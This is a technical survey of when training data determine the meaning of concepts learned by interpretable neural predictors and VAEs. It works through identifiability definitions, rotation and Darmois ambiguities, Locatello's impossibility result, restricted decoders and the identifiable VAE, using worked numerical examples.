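# Identifiability of Learned Concepts in Interpretable Neural Predictors

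## What it means for a learned concept to be identifiable

A concept-based predictor is a neural network that maps an input, such as an X-ray, to a small number of high-level properties, called concepts, and then computes its answer from the concepts alone. Researchers build such models so that a person can check the reasoning behind an answer, but the check is of little use if the concept values do not mean what their names suggest. Identifiability theory, a part of statistics, studies when data determine the hidden quantities in a model and when many different sets of those quantities fit the data equally well. For concept-based predictors, it gives the conditions under which training data can determine what a concept means.

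*Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders* (Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital that wants to classify diseases from medical images and show the doctor which features, such as heart shape or lung shape, each prediction is based on. The output for one patient might read "heart shape 1.4, lung shape −0.3, atelectasis likely" (atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung). For "heart shape 1.4" to be true of this patient, the number has to change when the outline of the heart changes and stay the same when only the lungs or the scanner settings differ, which a correct diagnosis does not guarantee.

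### The two parts of the predictor

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) treats every model of this kind as a pair of functions. The concept extractor, usually a deep network, turns the input into concept values. The inference layer turns those values into a label, and designers keep it simple so that people can read it. With a linear layer, the score for a disease is a weighted sum of the concepts. The weight on heart shape gives that concept's importance across all patients, and the weight multiplied by one patient's value gives the concept's contribution to that patient's prediction.

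Older explanation methods often highlight pixels rather than concepts. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a red sports car that a classifier tags as "positive". A heat map over the car does not show whether the classifier chose that label because the object is a car, because it is red, or because it is sporty. Concepts can distinguish these explanations, provided that each variable stands for one of the three properties.

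Designers get their concepts in different ways. The original *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) used human annotations for each concept. One of its tasks was to predict a four-level grade of osteoarthritis, using 36,369 annotated data points from a knee X-ray study. Annotation is expensive and takes experts' time, so other methods have a language or vision model supply the annotations, or learn the concepts without any concept labels. CLAP, the classifier of Taeb and colleagues, does the latter, learning only from images and disease labels.

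Without concept labels, we can infer little about what a model's concepts mean from its accuracy. Let $h$ be heart shape and $l$ lung shape, and let the correct score for some disease be $2h + l$. A second model could compute $u = h + l$ and $v = h - l$ and use the score $1.5u + 0.5v$, which is the same for every patient. If someone then names $u$ "heart shape", the doctor will see a heart measurement that can rise when only the lungs have changed. Taeb and colleagues similarly note that the concepts in a plain predictive model can be arbitrary linear transformations of the true ones without any loss of accuracy.

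### A formal definition

To say that a learned concept is right or wrong, the theory needs something for it to be right about. It therefore assumes a process that generated the data. Hidden, or latent, variables $z$ describe the patient and the recording conditions. A function $f$, the decoder, turns them into an image, and noise enters at the end:

$$x = f(z) + \varepsilon.$$

The latent variables relevant to the disease label $y$ are the core factors, which are the ground-truth concepts in the hospital example. Style factors, such as a scanner's properties, affect only the image's appearance. The concept extractor has to work backwards from $x$ to the core part of $z$.

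Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, state the strict definition. (ICA, independent component analysis, is the recovery of independent hidden signals from mixtures of them.) Let $\theta$ collect everything the model has to learn, including the decoder and the distribution of $z$, and let $p_\theta(x)$ be the distribution of images that results. The model is identifiable if, for all $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

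$$p_\theta(x) = p_{\theta'}(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \theta = \theta'.$$

Two different settings then never produce the same data distribution. If the data include labels or other observed quantities, the distribution covers them too.

Strict equality asks for more than anyone needs. No dataset can determine whether heart shape is variable 1 or variable 2, or whether its unit is a centimetre or an inch. The usual definition replaces $\theta = \theta'$ with $\theta \sim \theta'$, where $\sim$ is an equivalence relation that lists the changes one is willing to ignore. Take the case without noise and with a decoder that never maps two different $z$ to the same image. One model reads the concepts of image $x$ as $f^{-1}(x)$, a rival model as $f'^{-1}(x)$. The concepts are identifiable up to a class $\mathcal{H}$ of transformations if any two models that give the same data distribution satisfy

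$$f'^{-1}(x) = h\big(f^{-1}(x)\big) \quad \text{for every image } x$$

with a single $h$ from $\mathcal{H}$. Everything then depends on how large $\mathcal{H}$ is. A theorem that promises identifiability up to some enormous class promises very little.

### From strong to weak guarantees

Four classes recur in the literature. The examples below use heart shape $h$, lung shape $l$ and a style factor $s$, say image brightness.

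| Identifiable up to | What may differ between two models that fit | Example of learned variables |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and scaling | Order of the concepts, and the unit and sign of each | $(-2l,\ 3h,\ 0.5s)$ |
| Element-wise invertible change | Also the shape of each scale | $(l^3,\ \tanh h,\ s)$ |
| Block-wise change | Any invertible mixing inside a group, none between groups | $\big((h+l)^3,\ h-l,\ s\big)$ |
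| Linear change | Any invertible linear mixing of all the variables | $(h+l+s,\ h-l,\ s-h)$ |

Taeb and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, CLAP identifies concepts up to permutation and scaling. Authors often also allow a shift of the zero point. The sign matters in practice because a higher value of the learned variable may mean a narrower heart, and someone has to look at images to find out.

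An element-wise change still leaves one variable per concept. Bortolotti and colleagues base their notion of "intended semantics" on this class of changes, and also require the inference layer, the second half of the predictor, to undo the reordering and rescaling before it applies the correct rule. This requirement is needed because a model can have good concepts and still combine them by a rule that fails on new data.

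Under block-wise identifiability, groups of variables keep their meaning even though the single variables within them do not. The separation of content from style is closely related. Marconato and colleagues define it by requiring that the content part of the representation stay the same when an intervention changes the style factors and holds the content factors fixed. Heart and lung may still be thoroughly mixed within that part. A hospital could rely on the content part of such a model not to change with the scanner, but could not read a heart measurement from it.

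Linear identifiability ranks last because each learned variable may mix all the true ones. The ranking reflects how much a reader can learn from one variable, and the classes are not strictly nested, since cubing a variable is an element-wise change but not a linear one. Linear mixing is, however, relatively easy to undo. Without noise, four images with known values of $h$, $l$ and $s$ are generally enough to solve for the mixing of three variables, including the shift, whereas an arbitrary nonlinear mixing inside a block has no similarly simple solution. In *ICE-BeeM*, a paper on a type of density model that needs no normalization, Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020) call the linear form weak identifiability and the scaled permutation strong identifiability. They note that the weak form may be enough for a downstream classifier, because the boundaries between classes survive the change.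 It is not enough when single variables matter, as in their example of a method that infers causes by testing individual latent variables for independence, or when a doctor reads a variable labeled "heart shape".

### Identified, found, understood

Discussions of interpretable models often run three separate claims together.

Identifiability is a property of a model family and a data distribution. It concerns what unlimited data would determine, so a theorem can hold while a particular network, trained on a few thousand images with an optimizer stuck in a poor solution, learns the wrong concepts. Training can also find the right concepts in a model that is not identifiable, by luck or through some quirk of the architecture, but then nothing in the fit to the data distinguishes that run from one that learned the wrong concepts. Accurate label predictions do not prove that the concepts are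 right either, since a predictor can reach them through concepts with the wrong meaning, a failure that Bortolotti and colleagues study as reasoning shortcuts.

Understanding a learned concept involves a person as well as a model. In CLAP, the concepts start as numbered variables, and an expert names them by looking at latent traversals, which are series of decoded images in which one variable changes while the others stay fixed. Marconato and colleagues argue that interpretability depends on who is reading. The word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation to a doctor but meaningless to a patient. They define alignment between the machine's concepts and a person's, and show that it is a strictly stronger requirement than having one variable per true factor. For example, a learned variable that codes severity grades 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 1, 4 and 2 is an invertible function of the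 grade and loses no information, but nobody could read severity from it without a key.

A system can also have more than one correct set of "true" concepts. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature fixes the resistance, and current and resistance together fix the voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A model that recovers all four is correct, and so is one that recovers only temperature and current. Which description is appropriate depends on the task. An identifiability theorem takes one list of ground-truth concepts as given, so the modeller has to justify that list.

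### How a variational autoencoder learns latent variables

Much of the work on identifiable concepts uses the variational autoencoder, or VAE. A VAE has an explicit decoder, so researchers can inspect its assumptions about how images arise. The decoder also generates the traversals that people use to name the concepts.

A VAE starts from a prior distribution $p(z)$ over the latent variables, in the basic version a standard Gaussian, and a decoder network that gives the distribution $p_\theta(x \mid z)$ of images for each $z$. One would like to choose $\theta$ to make the training images as probable as possible. The probability of a single image is

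$$p_\theta(x) = \int p_\theta(x \mid z)\, p(z)\, dz,$$

an average over every latent state that might have produced it. With a neural network inside the integral there is no formula for the result. The posterior $p_\theta(z \mid x)$, the distribution of latent states given an image, is out of reach for the same reason.

The VAE therefore trains a second network, the encoder, to approximate the posterior. For each image the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every latent variable, which define a Gaussian $q_\phi(z \mid x)$. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) derives the training objective in a few lines. Since $\log p_\theta(x)$ does not depend on $z$, averaging it over $q_\phi$ changes nothing. Replace $p_\theta(x)$ by $p_\theta(x,z)/p_\theta(z \mid x)$, multiply and divide by $q_\phi(z \mid x)$, and split the logarithm:

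$$\log p_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\big[\log p_\theta(x,z) - \log q_\phi(z \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z \mid x)\big).$$

The last term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The first term on the right, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO), therefore cannot exceed the true log-likelihood $\log p_\theta(x)$, and the gap between them is exactly the encoder's error. Raising the ELBO improves the fit to the images, makes the encoder more accurate, or both.

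A rearrangement shows what the network does in training:

$$\text{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

If the decoder adds Gaussian noise of variance $\tau^2$, the first term is, up to a constant, $-1/(2\tau^2)$ times the average squared difference between the image and its reconstruction. The second term penalizes codes that deviate from the prior. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that this penalty keeps the codes spread over the region that the prior covers, and that decoding a point from an empty region gives meaningless output. Traversals depend on this spread because they involve decoding points that no training image occupied.

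The average is over random draws from $q_\phi$, and gradients do not pass through a random draw. Writing the draw as $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ from a fixed standard Gaussian, moves the randomness outside the network, so ordinary gradient descent can train the encoder and decoder together.

The training objective of a VAE, the ELBO, has no term for the true latent variables. A VAE that reaches the best possible ELBO has matched the distribution of the images, but Khemakhem and colleagues write that its other learned distributions are "generally, quite meaningless" unless the model is identifiable.

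### Measuring recovery with the mean correlation coefficient

On synthetic data the true concepts are available, so one can check whether training found them. The standard score is the mean correlation coefficient, MCC. It has to ignore the order, sign and unit of the learned variables. Taking absolute correlations deals with sign and unit, and a matching step deals with order. For $d$ concepts,

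$$\mathrm{MCC} = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{d} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \big|\mathrm{corr}(z_j, \hat z_{\pi(j)})\big|,$$

where $\hat z$ are the learned variables and $\pi$ runs over all ways to pair each true concept with a learned variable of its own. Suppose a test gives these correlations:

| | Learned variable 1 | Learned variable 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heart shape | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Lung shape | −0.65 | 0.20 |

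Two pairings are possible. Pairing heart with 1 and lung with 2 gives an average of $(0.75 + 0.20)/2 = 0.475$. Pairing heart with 2 and lung with 1 gives $(0.60 + 0.65)/2 = 0.625$, so the MCC is 0.625. The best pairing leaves out the largest entry in the table, so the pairs have to be chosen together rather than one at a time. Ten concepts allow 3,628,800 pairings, so programs use an assignment algorithm that finds the best one without listing them all.

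Some authors use the name for a looser score. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) picks the best-correlated feature for each concept separately, so the same feature can be picked for more than one concept. With absolute values, that rule would give 0.70 here and would not show that learned variable 1 responds to both heart and lung.

The MCC belongs to the strong end of the ranking above. In the model with $u = h + l$ and $v = h - l$, if $h$ and $l$ are independent with equal variance, every correlation in the table is about 0.71 in size, and so is the MCC. Yet a linear regression from $u$ and $v$ recovers the true concepts perfectly, with $R^2 = 1$. Joshi and colleagues therefore use $R^2$ for claims of linear identifiability and the MCC for claims about single variables. A score of 0.71 can look like a partial success even though each learned variable is half heart and half lung. The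 score also depends on the type of correlation used. If a learned variable is the cube of a concept with a standard Gaussian distribution, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is only about 0.77, while the rank (Spearman) correlation is 1. The MCC can also be too high, for instance when the true concepts are themselves strongly correlated.

Real X-rays come without true values of $z$. In their experiments with ICE-BeeM on real images, Khemakhem and colleagues instead trained the same model from different random starting points and computed the MCC between the resulting representations. A consistently high MCC means that the random start has little influence on what the model learns. This is weaker evidence than a match with known concepts, because all the runs may learn the same variables even if those variables correspond to nothing a doctor would name.

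## Why unlabelled data cannot settle the concepts

A hospital may have a large archive of X-rays without disease labels or expert annotations. How far the images alone determine the concepts depends on the decoder and the distribution of the latent variables. The concepts are ambiguous even in the simplest model, which has Gaussian latents and a linear decoder.

### Rotated Gaussians

Let heart shape $h$ and lung shape $l$ be independent standard Gaussian variables, and turn the pair by 45 degrees:

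$$a = \frac{h - l}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad b = \frac{h + l}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Each new variable has variance $(1+1)/2 = 1$, and their covariance is $(1-1)/2 = 0$. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so $(a, b)$ has the same distribution as $(h, l)$. A patient with $h = 1.4$ and $l = -0.3$ has $a = 1.20$ and $b = 0.78$. The standard Gaussian density depends only on the sum of squares, which is 2.05 in both descriptions.

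Suppose that an "image" consists of two measurements, $x_1 = 2h + l$ and $x_2 = h + l$. In the rotated variables, these become $x_1 = (a + 3b)/\sqrt 2$ and $x_2 = \sqrt 2\, b$. Both decoders produce 2.5 and 1.1 for this patient. Across all patients, both give variances of 5 and 2 and a covariance of 3, which fully determine a Gaussian with mean zero. The measurements still have different meanings in the two models, because $x_2$ depends on both $h$ and $l$ in the first but only on $b$ in the second.

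Statisticians have known this problem for decades as factor rotation in factor analysis. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that the decoder matrix has $n^2$ entries, but $n$ measurements give only about $n^2/2$ distinct covariances to determine them. They add that VAEs usually assume a Gaussian prior and therefore have the same ambiguity, no matter how deep the decoder is.

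### Why non-Gaussian sources escape

Let $h$ and $l$ instead be uniform between $-\sqrt 3$ and $\sqrt 3$, which again gives variance 1. The possible pairs $(h, l)$ fill a square, and the rotation turns the square into a diamond. The variables $a$ and $b$ are still uncorrelated but no longer independent. The largest possible $a$, about 2.45, occurs only when $h$ is at its maximum and $l$ at its minimum, and then $b$ must be 0. An analyst who requires independent latents can therefore reject the rotated model.

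Linear independent component analysis uses this difference. By the central limit theorem, sums of independent variables tend to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves. The average fourth power is 1.8 for $h$ and 2.4 for $a$, against 3 for a standard Gaussian. An algorithm can therefore recover the original sources by searching for the least Gaussian combinations of the measurements. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) restates Comon's 1994 theorem, which guarantees recovery up to permutation and scaling if at most one of the independent sources is Gaussian.

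For sources with smooth densities, Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose two linear models fit the same data. Their latents then satisfy $z' = Bz$ for some matrix $B$, and once every latent has unit variance, $B$ is orthogonal, which means a rotation or reflection. Because the components of $z'$ are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of functions of one variable each, so all its mixed second derivatives are zero. In matrix form, this means that

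$$B D B^\top \ \text{is diagonal, where } D = \mathrm{diag}\big((\log p_i)''(z_i)\big)$$

and $p_i$ is the density of source $i$. For a non-Gaussian source, the second derivative varies with $z_i$, so one can pick a point where the entries of $D$ all differ. A symmetric matrix with distinct eigenvalues has only one set of eigenvectors, up to order and sign, and for a diagonal matrix those are the coordinate axes. $B$ can then only reorder the sources and flip their signs. For standard Gaussians, every entry of $D$ is $-1$ at every point, $BDB^\top$ equals $-I$ for any orthogonal $B$, and the condition rules out nothing.

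### The Darmois construction

An X-ray is not a linear function of heart and lung shape. Once the decoder may be any smooth invertible function, having non-Gaussian sources no longer helps identify them. A construction from the early 1950s by the statistician Georges Darmois shows this. The construction starts with any two measurements $x_1$ and $x_2$ that have a joint density.

1. Replace $x_1$ by its rank, $y_1 = P(X_1 \le x_1)$, the share of patients with a smaller value. Ranks are uniform between 0 and 1.
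2. Among the patients who share the same $x_1$, replace $x_2$ by its rank, $y_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1)$. In every such group $y_2$ is uniform, so its distribution is the same for all values of $x_1$, which makes it independent of $y_1$.
3. Go backwards. The rank $y_1$ determines $x_1$, and then $y_2$ determines $x_2$. This gives a decoder that generates the data from two independent latents.

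With more measurements, one ranks each among the patients who agree on all the earlier ones.

As an example, rescale heart and lung shape so that both are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the measurements be $x_1 = h + l$ and $x_2 = l$. For patients with $h + l \le 1$ the construction gives

$$y_1 = \frac{(h+l)^2}{2}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{l}{h+l},$$

with a similar formula for the rest. A patient with $h = 0.3$ and $l = 0.2$ gets $y_1 = 0.125$ and $y_2 = 0.40$. If only the heart changes, to $h = 0.6$, the values become 0.32 and 0.25. Both learned variables have moved, and yet they are independent and uniform, exactly like the true ones. Linear independent component analysis would have found $h$ and $l$ here, because the rival decoder is curved: it computes the lung measurement as $y_2\sqrt{2y_1}$.

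The analyst could start from $x_2$ instead of $x_1$, or from some smooth function of both measurements, and get a different pair of independent latents. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that any observed variable could count as one of the hidden components if independence is the only requirement. A single pixel of the X-ray would then qualify as a "concept" just as well as the shape of the heart.

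Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, generalized the construction. They showed that there are infinitely many solutions if the class of decoders is unrestricted, and how to build families of them. Their result concerns independent draws from one fixed distribution and need not hold for data with more structure, such as time series.

### A rotation that changes with the radius

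Some rival solutions keep even the Gaussian distribution intact while bending the concepts. Write a pair of standard Gaussian latents in polar coordinates, with radius $r$ and angle $\varphi$, and turn each point by an angle that depends on its radius:

$$(r, \varphi) \;\mapsto\; \big(r,\ \varphi + \alpha(r)\big).$$

The map leaves $r$ unchanged, and the Gaussian density depends only on $r$. The map also preserves area, because it rotates each thin ring about the origin. The new pair is therefore also standard Gaussian, for any smooth $\alpha$.

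Suppose the turn is 45 degrees times $r^2$ and the patients have average lungs, $l = 0$. For $h = 1$ the learned variables are $(0.71,\ 0.71)$. A linear map would send $h = 2$ to twice those values, but the turn is now 180 degrees, so the result is $(-2,\ 0)$. As the heart measurement goes from 0 to 1 to 2, the first learned variable rises from 0 to 0.71 and then falls to $-2$, so no change of unit, sign or scale can convert it into the heart measurement.

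Buchholz and colleagues describe a version for uniform latents in a cube, in which the rotation acts only inside a ball and shrinks to zero at the ball's surface, leaving the decoder unchanged outside it. Even a hospital that knew the true concept values of all its extreme patients could still have the wrong concepts for everyone in between, unless it knew more about the decoder.

### What the impossibility theorem excludes

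Machine-learning researchers call a representation disentangled if a change in one true factor changes only one learned variable. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, first posted as a preprint in 2018, proved that data without labels cannot guarantee this. Their Theorem 1 assumes at least two latent variables with a density that factorizes, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. There are then infinitely many invertible maps $T$ such that $T(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ and, almost everywhere,

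$$\frac{\partial T_i(z)}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

Every new variable thus depends on every old one.

The proof reduces the general case to the rotated Gaussian. Let $F_i$ be the cumulative distribution function of $z_i$, and $\Phi$ that of a standard Gaussian. The function $G_i(z_i) = \Phi^{-1}(F_i(z_i))$ first turns each latent into a rank and then into a standard Gaussian variable, without mixing it with the others. An orthogonal matrix $A$ with no zero entries mixes the results, and the inverse of $G$ restores the original distributions:

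$$T(z) = G^{-1}\big(A\,G(z)\big).$$

By the chain rule, $\partial T_i/\partial z_j$ is $A_{ij}$ times nonzero factors, so it is nonzero too. Infinitely many matrices are suitable, and each gives a different $T$.

For two uniform concepts, one such matrix has the rows $(0.8, -0.6)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$. A patient at the median on both concepts, $(0.5, 0.5)$, stays there. If lung shape alone rises to 0.9, the new variables become 0.22 and 0.15.

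If a method uses only images and recovers the true concepts $z$ perfectly, it fails in a second world whose true concepts are $\hat z = T(z)$ and whose decoder undoes $T$ before applying the original decoder. The images have the same distribution in both worlds, so the method still recovers $z$, and each variable it learns is a mixture of the second world's true concepts. The theorem therefore rules out any guarantee that a method using only images will recover the true concepts for all decoders and independent latents.

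If the decoder must belong to a limited class, the second world's decoder may fall outside it. The two worlds may also produce different data if the data include more than single images, such as labels that shift the distribution of the concepts (the subject of the next section). The theorem does not establish how often training will end in a mixture. A method's built-in tendencies, called inductive biases, may happen to suit real images, though Locatello and colleagues stress that the match must be with the dataset as well as within the model. Their proof covers only independent latents, though they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

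### Twelve thousand trained models

The same paper tested whether six existing methods, all variants of the VAE, have suitable preferences. The β-VAE multiplies the KL term of the ELBO by a factor, usually above 1, and AnnealedVAE gradually loosens a limit on that term. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalize statistical dependence between the latent codes but estimate it differently. DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II push the covariance matrix of the codes towards the identity.

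Locatello and colleagues trained each method on seven datasets at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per setting, for a total of 12,600 models. All models had the same network architecture and ten latent variables. The images showed simple shapes, toy objects and cars, with known true factors, and three of the datasets added random colours, noise or patches of Munch's *The Scream*. The researchers scored every model with six measures of disentanglement. One of these, the mutual information gap, measures the difference between how much the two most informative latents reveal about a given factor. For the Gaussian pair rotated by 45 degrees, the gap would be zero, because $a$ and $b$ reveal equally much about the heart.

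The penalties mostly made randomly sampled codes less correlated, as intended. But researchers normally use the encoder's mean as the representation, and for most methods the means became more correlated as the penalty grew. On average, the method explained only 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the rest, so a run with a bad setting could outscore a run with a good one if its seed was luckier.

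A large spread in scores would do little harm if one could recognize the good runs without labels. The study compared the disentanglement scores with quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, the KL term and the ELBO itself, and found some correlations but no consistent pattern. To test whether settings transfer, it also took the setting that scored best on one dataset and measure, trained a model with that setting from another seed, and checked how often this model did at least as well as one chosen at random.

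| Test conditions for the chosen setting | At least as good as a random model |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, same measure | 80.7% |
| Same dataset, different measure | 62.6% |
| Different dataset, same measure | 59.3% |
| Different dataset, different measure | 54.9% |

The top row requires true factor values for the dataset in question, which a hospital without labels does not have. For a new dataset, the advantage over random choice is small, and a transferred setting gives no way to identify which seed was good.

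The researchers fixed the architecture and the six penalty strengths in advance, so some method might do better with other choices. The images were also much simpler than X-rays. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), raised the totals to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same conclusion about selecting models. Some of the models did separate the factors well, but only a researcher with access to the true factors could have identified them. The later section on finite training discusses why those models succeeded.

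### Restricting the decoder

Except for plain rotations of Gaussian latents, which keep a linear decoder linear, all the rival solutions above involve nonlinear changes to the decoder. A natural response is to restrict which decoders are allowed, but it is difficult to rule out enough of the rivals without also excluding the decoder that produced the data.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen took a first step in 1999 with conformal decoders, which preserve angles locally. They showed that in two dimensions, under some further assumptions, such a decoder is unique up to a rotation. Buchholz and colleagues extended this result to three or more dimensions and removed the rotation ambiguity. The concepts are then identifiable up to order, sign, a shift and one common change of unit, if the densities meet a mild condition and at most one source is Gaussian. By a theorem of Liouville, conformal maps from a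 space of three or more dimensions to itself consist only of shifts, rotations, reflections, changes of scale and inversions.

If an X-ray decoder were conformal, a small change in heart shape and an equally small change in lung shape would always alter the image by equal amounts and in perpendicular directions. There is little reason to expect equal amounts, so Buchholz and colleagues also studied decoders that keep only the perpendicular directions. They proved a weaker, local result for this class. If the decoder's behaviour near the boundary is fixed, any smooth deformation in the interior changes the data or takes the decoder out of the class. Other solutions that a smooth deformation cannot reach may still exist, and they conjecture, but do not prove, full identifiability for typical cases.

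Some restrictions on the decoder, such as requiring it to preserve volume, do not settle the concepts. The radius-dependent rotation preserves volume, and the same paper proves that volume-preserving decoders leave the concepts ambiguous for any sufficiently smooth density. Preserving volume imposes one condition on the decoder's derivatives at each point, whereas conformality imposes 54 when there are ten latent variables.

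### Piecewise-affine decoders and clustered concepts

The most practical restriction comes from networks already in use. A ReLU network, whose units replace negative values with zero, is piecewise affine, meaning it divides its input space into regions and applies one linear map plus a shift in each. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) combines such a decoder with latents that follow a Gaussian mixture, a distribution of several Gaussian clusters. In the hospital, the clusters might be groups of patients with different conditions. The model is not given any patient's cluster or the number of clusters.

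Their basic theorem needs one condition on the decoder, weak injectivity. Each image in some small region of image space must come from exactly one latent state, and images with infinitely many possible latent states must have measure zero among the images the decoder can produce. If this condition holds and the noise distribution is known, the images determine the distribution of the latents up to an affine map.

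The argument starts from two models that fit the same data. In a small enough region, both decoders are affine and invertible, so the two latent distributions differ there only by an affine map. Gaussian mixture densities are analytic, so their values in one small region determine them everywhere. The same affine map must therefore relate the two distributions as a whole. Curved alternatives, such as the radius-dependent rotation, are ruled out because the decoder would no longer be piecewise affine.

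An affine map can still mix heart and lung. To rule this out, Kivva and colleagues also assume that the concepts are independent within each cluster and that, for some pair of clusters, no two concepts have the same ratio of variances. Suppose heart and lung both have variance 1 among healthy patients, while among patients with a disease heart has variance 4 and lung still has variance 1. If the learned variables were rotated by 45 degrees, they would have a correlation of 0.6 within the diseased group, which contradicts independence. The general proof can use the same fact about distinct eigenvalues as the linear case. The concepts are then identifiable without labels, up to permutation, scaling and a shift.

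If the disease had raised both variances to 4, both clusters would look the same from every direction, and the data could not rule out the rotation. The same is true of a standard VAE, whose prior is a single Gaussian cluster. If its decoder is a continuous, invertible ReLU network, the data determine the decoder only up to a rotation or reflection. The theorem therefore rules out the nonlinear alternatives but leaves the ambiguity described at the start of this section.

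Even with suitable clusters, the basic theorem covers only the distribution of concepts across patients. Reading one patient's concepts from one image also requires a decoder that never maps two latent states to the same image. Without any such condition, the data can fail to determine even the distribution. For example, the decoder $f(z) = |z|$, which folds the line at zero, produces the same data from three equal clusters centred at $-2$, $-1$ and $3$ as from three centred at $-2$, $1$ and $3$. The gaps between the centres are 1 and 4 in the first set and 3 and 2 in the second, so no shift or change of unit can turn one into the other.

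The assumptions are also hard to check. A ReLU decoder with enough units, or a mixture with enough clusters, can approximate any distribution. Kivva and colleagues count this as a strength because the model gives up no flexibility, but it also means that a good fit is no evidence that the true decoder is piecewise affine. A ReLU network can approximate a curved decoder so closely that a finite set of images would not reveal the difference, even though the theorem distinguishes the two given unlimited data. The paper leaves open how many images would be needed.

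In 50 small simulations, the true parameters were always the unique best fit by exact likelihood. Larger models have to use the ELBO instead, which the theorems do not cover. Across ten training runs of a clustered VAE on images of handwritten digits, the MCC between runs was about 0.9 after allowing for a linear map between them, but only about 0.7 for individual variables. The runs agreed fairly well on the latent space as a whole and less well on what each variable measured.

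## How a conditional prior makes a variational autoencoder identifiable

The theorem for the clustered model of Kivva and colleagues needs a piecewise-affine decoder, and the data do not include each patient's cluster. Hospitals often do record something related to the cluster, such as a diagnosis. In their paper on variational autoencoders and nonlinear ICA, first released as a preprint in 2019, Khemakhem and colleagues showed that such a record can replace most restrictions on the decoder. They call the recorded quantity $u$ an auxiliary variable and their model the identifiable VAE, or iVAE. Besides a diagnosis, $u$ can be a time index, the earlier values of a series, or a second recording of the same event. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes the auxiliary variable as the dominant device for making nonlinear models identifiable.

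### The model and its objective

An iVAE keeps the decoder $x = f(z) + \varepsilon$ but has a separate prior for each value of $u$:

$$p(x, z \mid u) = p_\varepsilon\big(x - f(z)\big)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid u).$$

The product means that the $n$ latents are independent among patients with the same $u$. The first factor does not contain $u$, so $u$ can affect the image only through $z$. If $u$ includes the scanner, for instance, at least one latent has to encode the scanner's effect on the image.

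Each $p(z_i \mid u)$ belongs to an exponential family, which means that its density has the form

$$p(z_i \mid u) = \frac{Q_i(z_i)}{Z_i(u)}\exp\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\Big].$$

The functions $T_{ij}$ are the sufficient statistics, and $u$ determines their weights $\lambda_{ij}$. $Q_i$ does not depend on $u$, and $Z_i$ makes the density integrate to 1. For a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$, expanding the square in the exponent gives

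$$-\frac{(z-m)^2}{2v} = \frac{m}{v}\,z - \frac{1}{2v}\,z^2 - \frac{m^2}{2v}.$$

If $u$ changes both the mean $m$ and the variance $v$, the statistics are $z$ and $z^2$, so $k = 2$. Their weights are $m/v$ and $-1/(2v)$. If the mean is always zero, only $z^2$ remains and $k = 1$. If the variance is always 1, only $z$ remains, because the $z^2$ term no longer depends on $u$ and moves into $Q_i$.

Training maximizes an ELBO, which Clapham et al. (2026), in *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models*, write as

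$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z \mid x,u)}\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x,u)\,\|\,p(z \mid u)\big).$$

The encoder now receives $u$ as well as the image. A small network or look-up table, trained with the rest of the model, supplies the prior's parameters for each $u$. The KL term therefore pulls each code towards the distribution for the patient's group instead of a single Gaussian shared by all patients, and these group distributions can differ in ways that a rotation would change.

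### What the theorems assume

The basic theorem has four conditions.

1. The Fourier transform of the noise density is nonzero almost everywhere. Gaussian noise satisfies this. The noise distribution is not among the learned parameters, so the theorem treats it as known.
2. The decoder $f$ is injective: it never maps two latent states to the same noise-free image.
3. The sufficient statistics are differentiable almost everywhere, and those of each latent are linearly independent on every set of positive measure.
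4. There are $nk + 1$ values $u_0, \dots, u_{nk}$ for which the $nk \times nk$ matrix $L$, with columns $\lambda(u_l) - \lambda(u_0)$, is invertible.

Suppose a second model, with decoder $\tilde f$ and statistics $\tilde T$, gives the same distribution of images for every $u$. Then there are an invertible matrix $A$ and a vector $c$ such that, for every noise-free image $x$,

$$T\big(f^{-1}(x)\big) = A\,\tilde T\big(\tilde f^{-1}(x)\big) + c.$$

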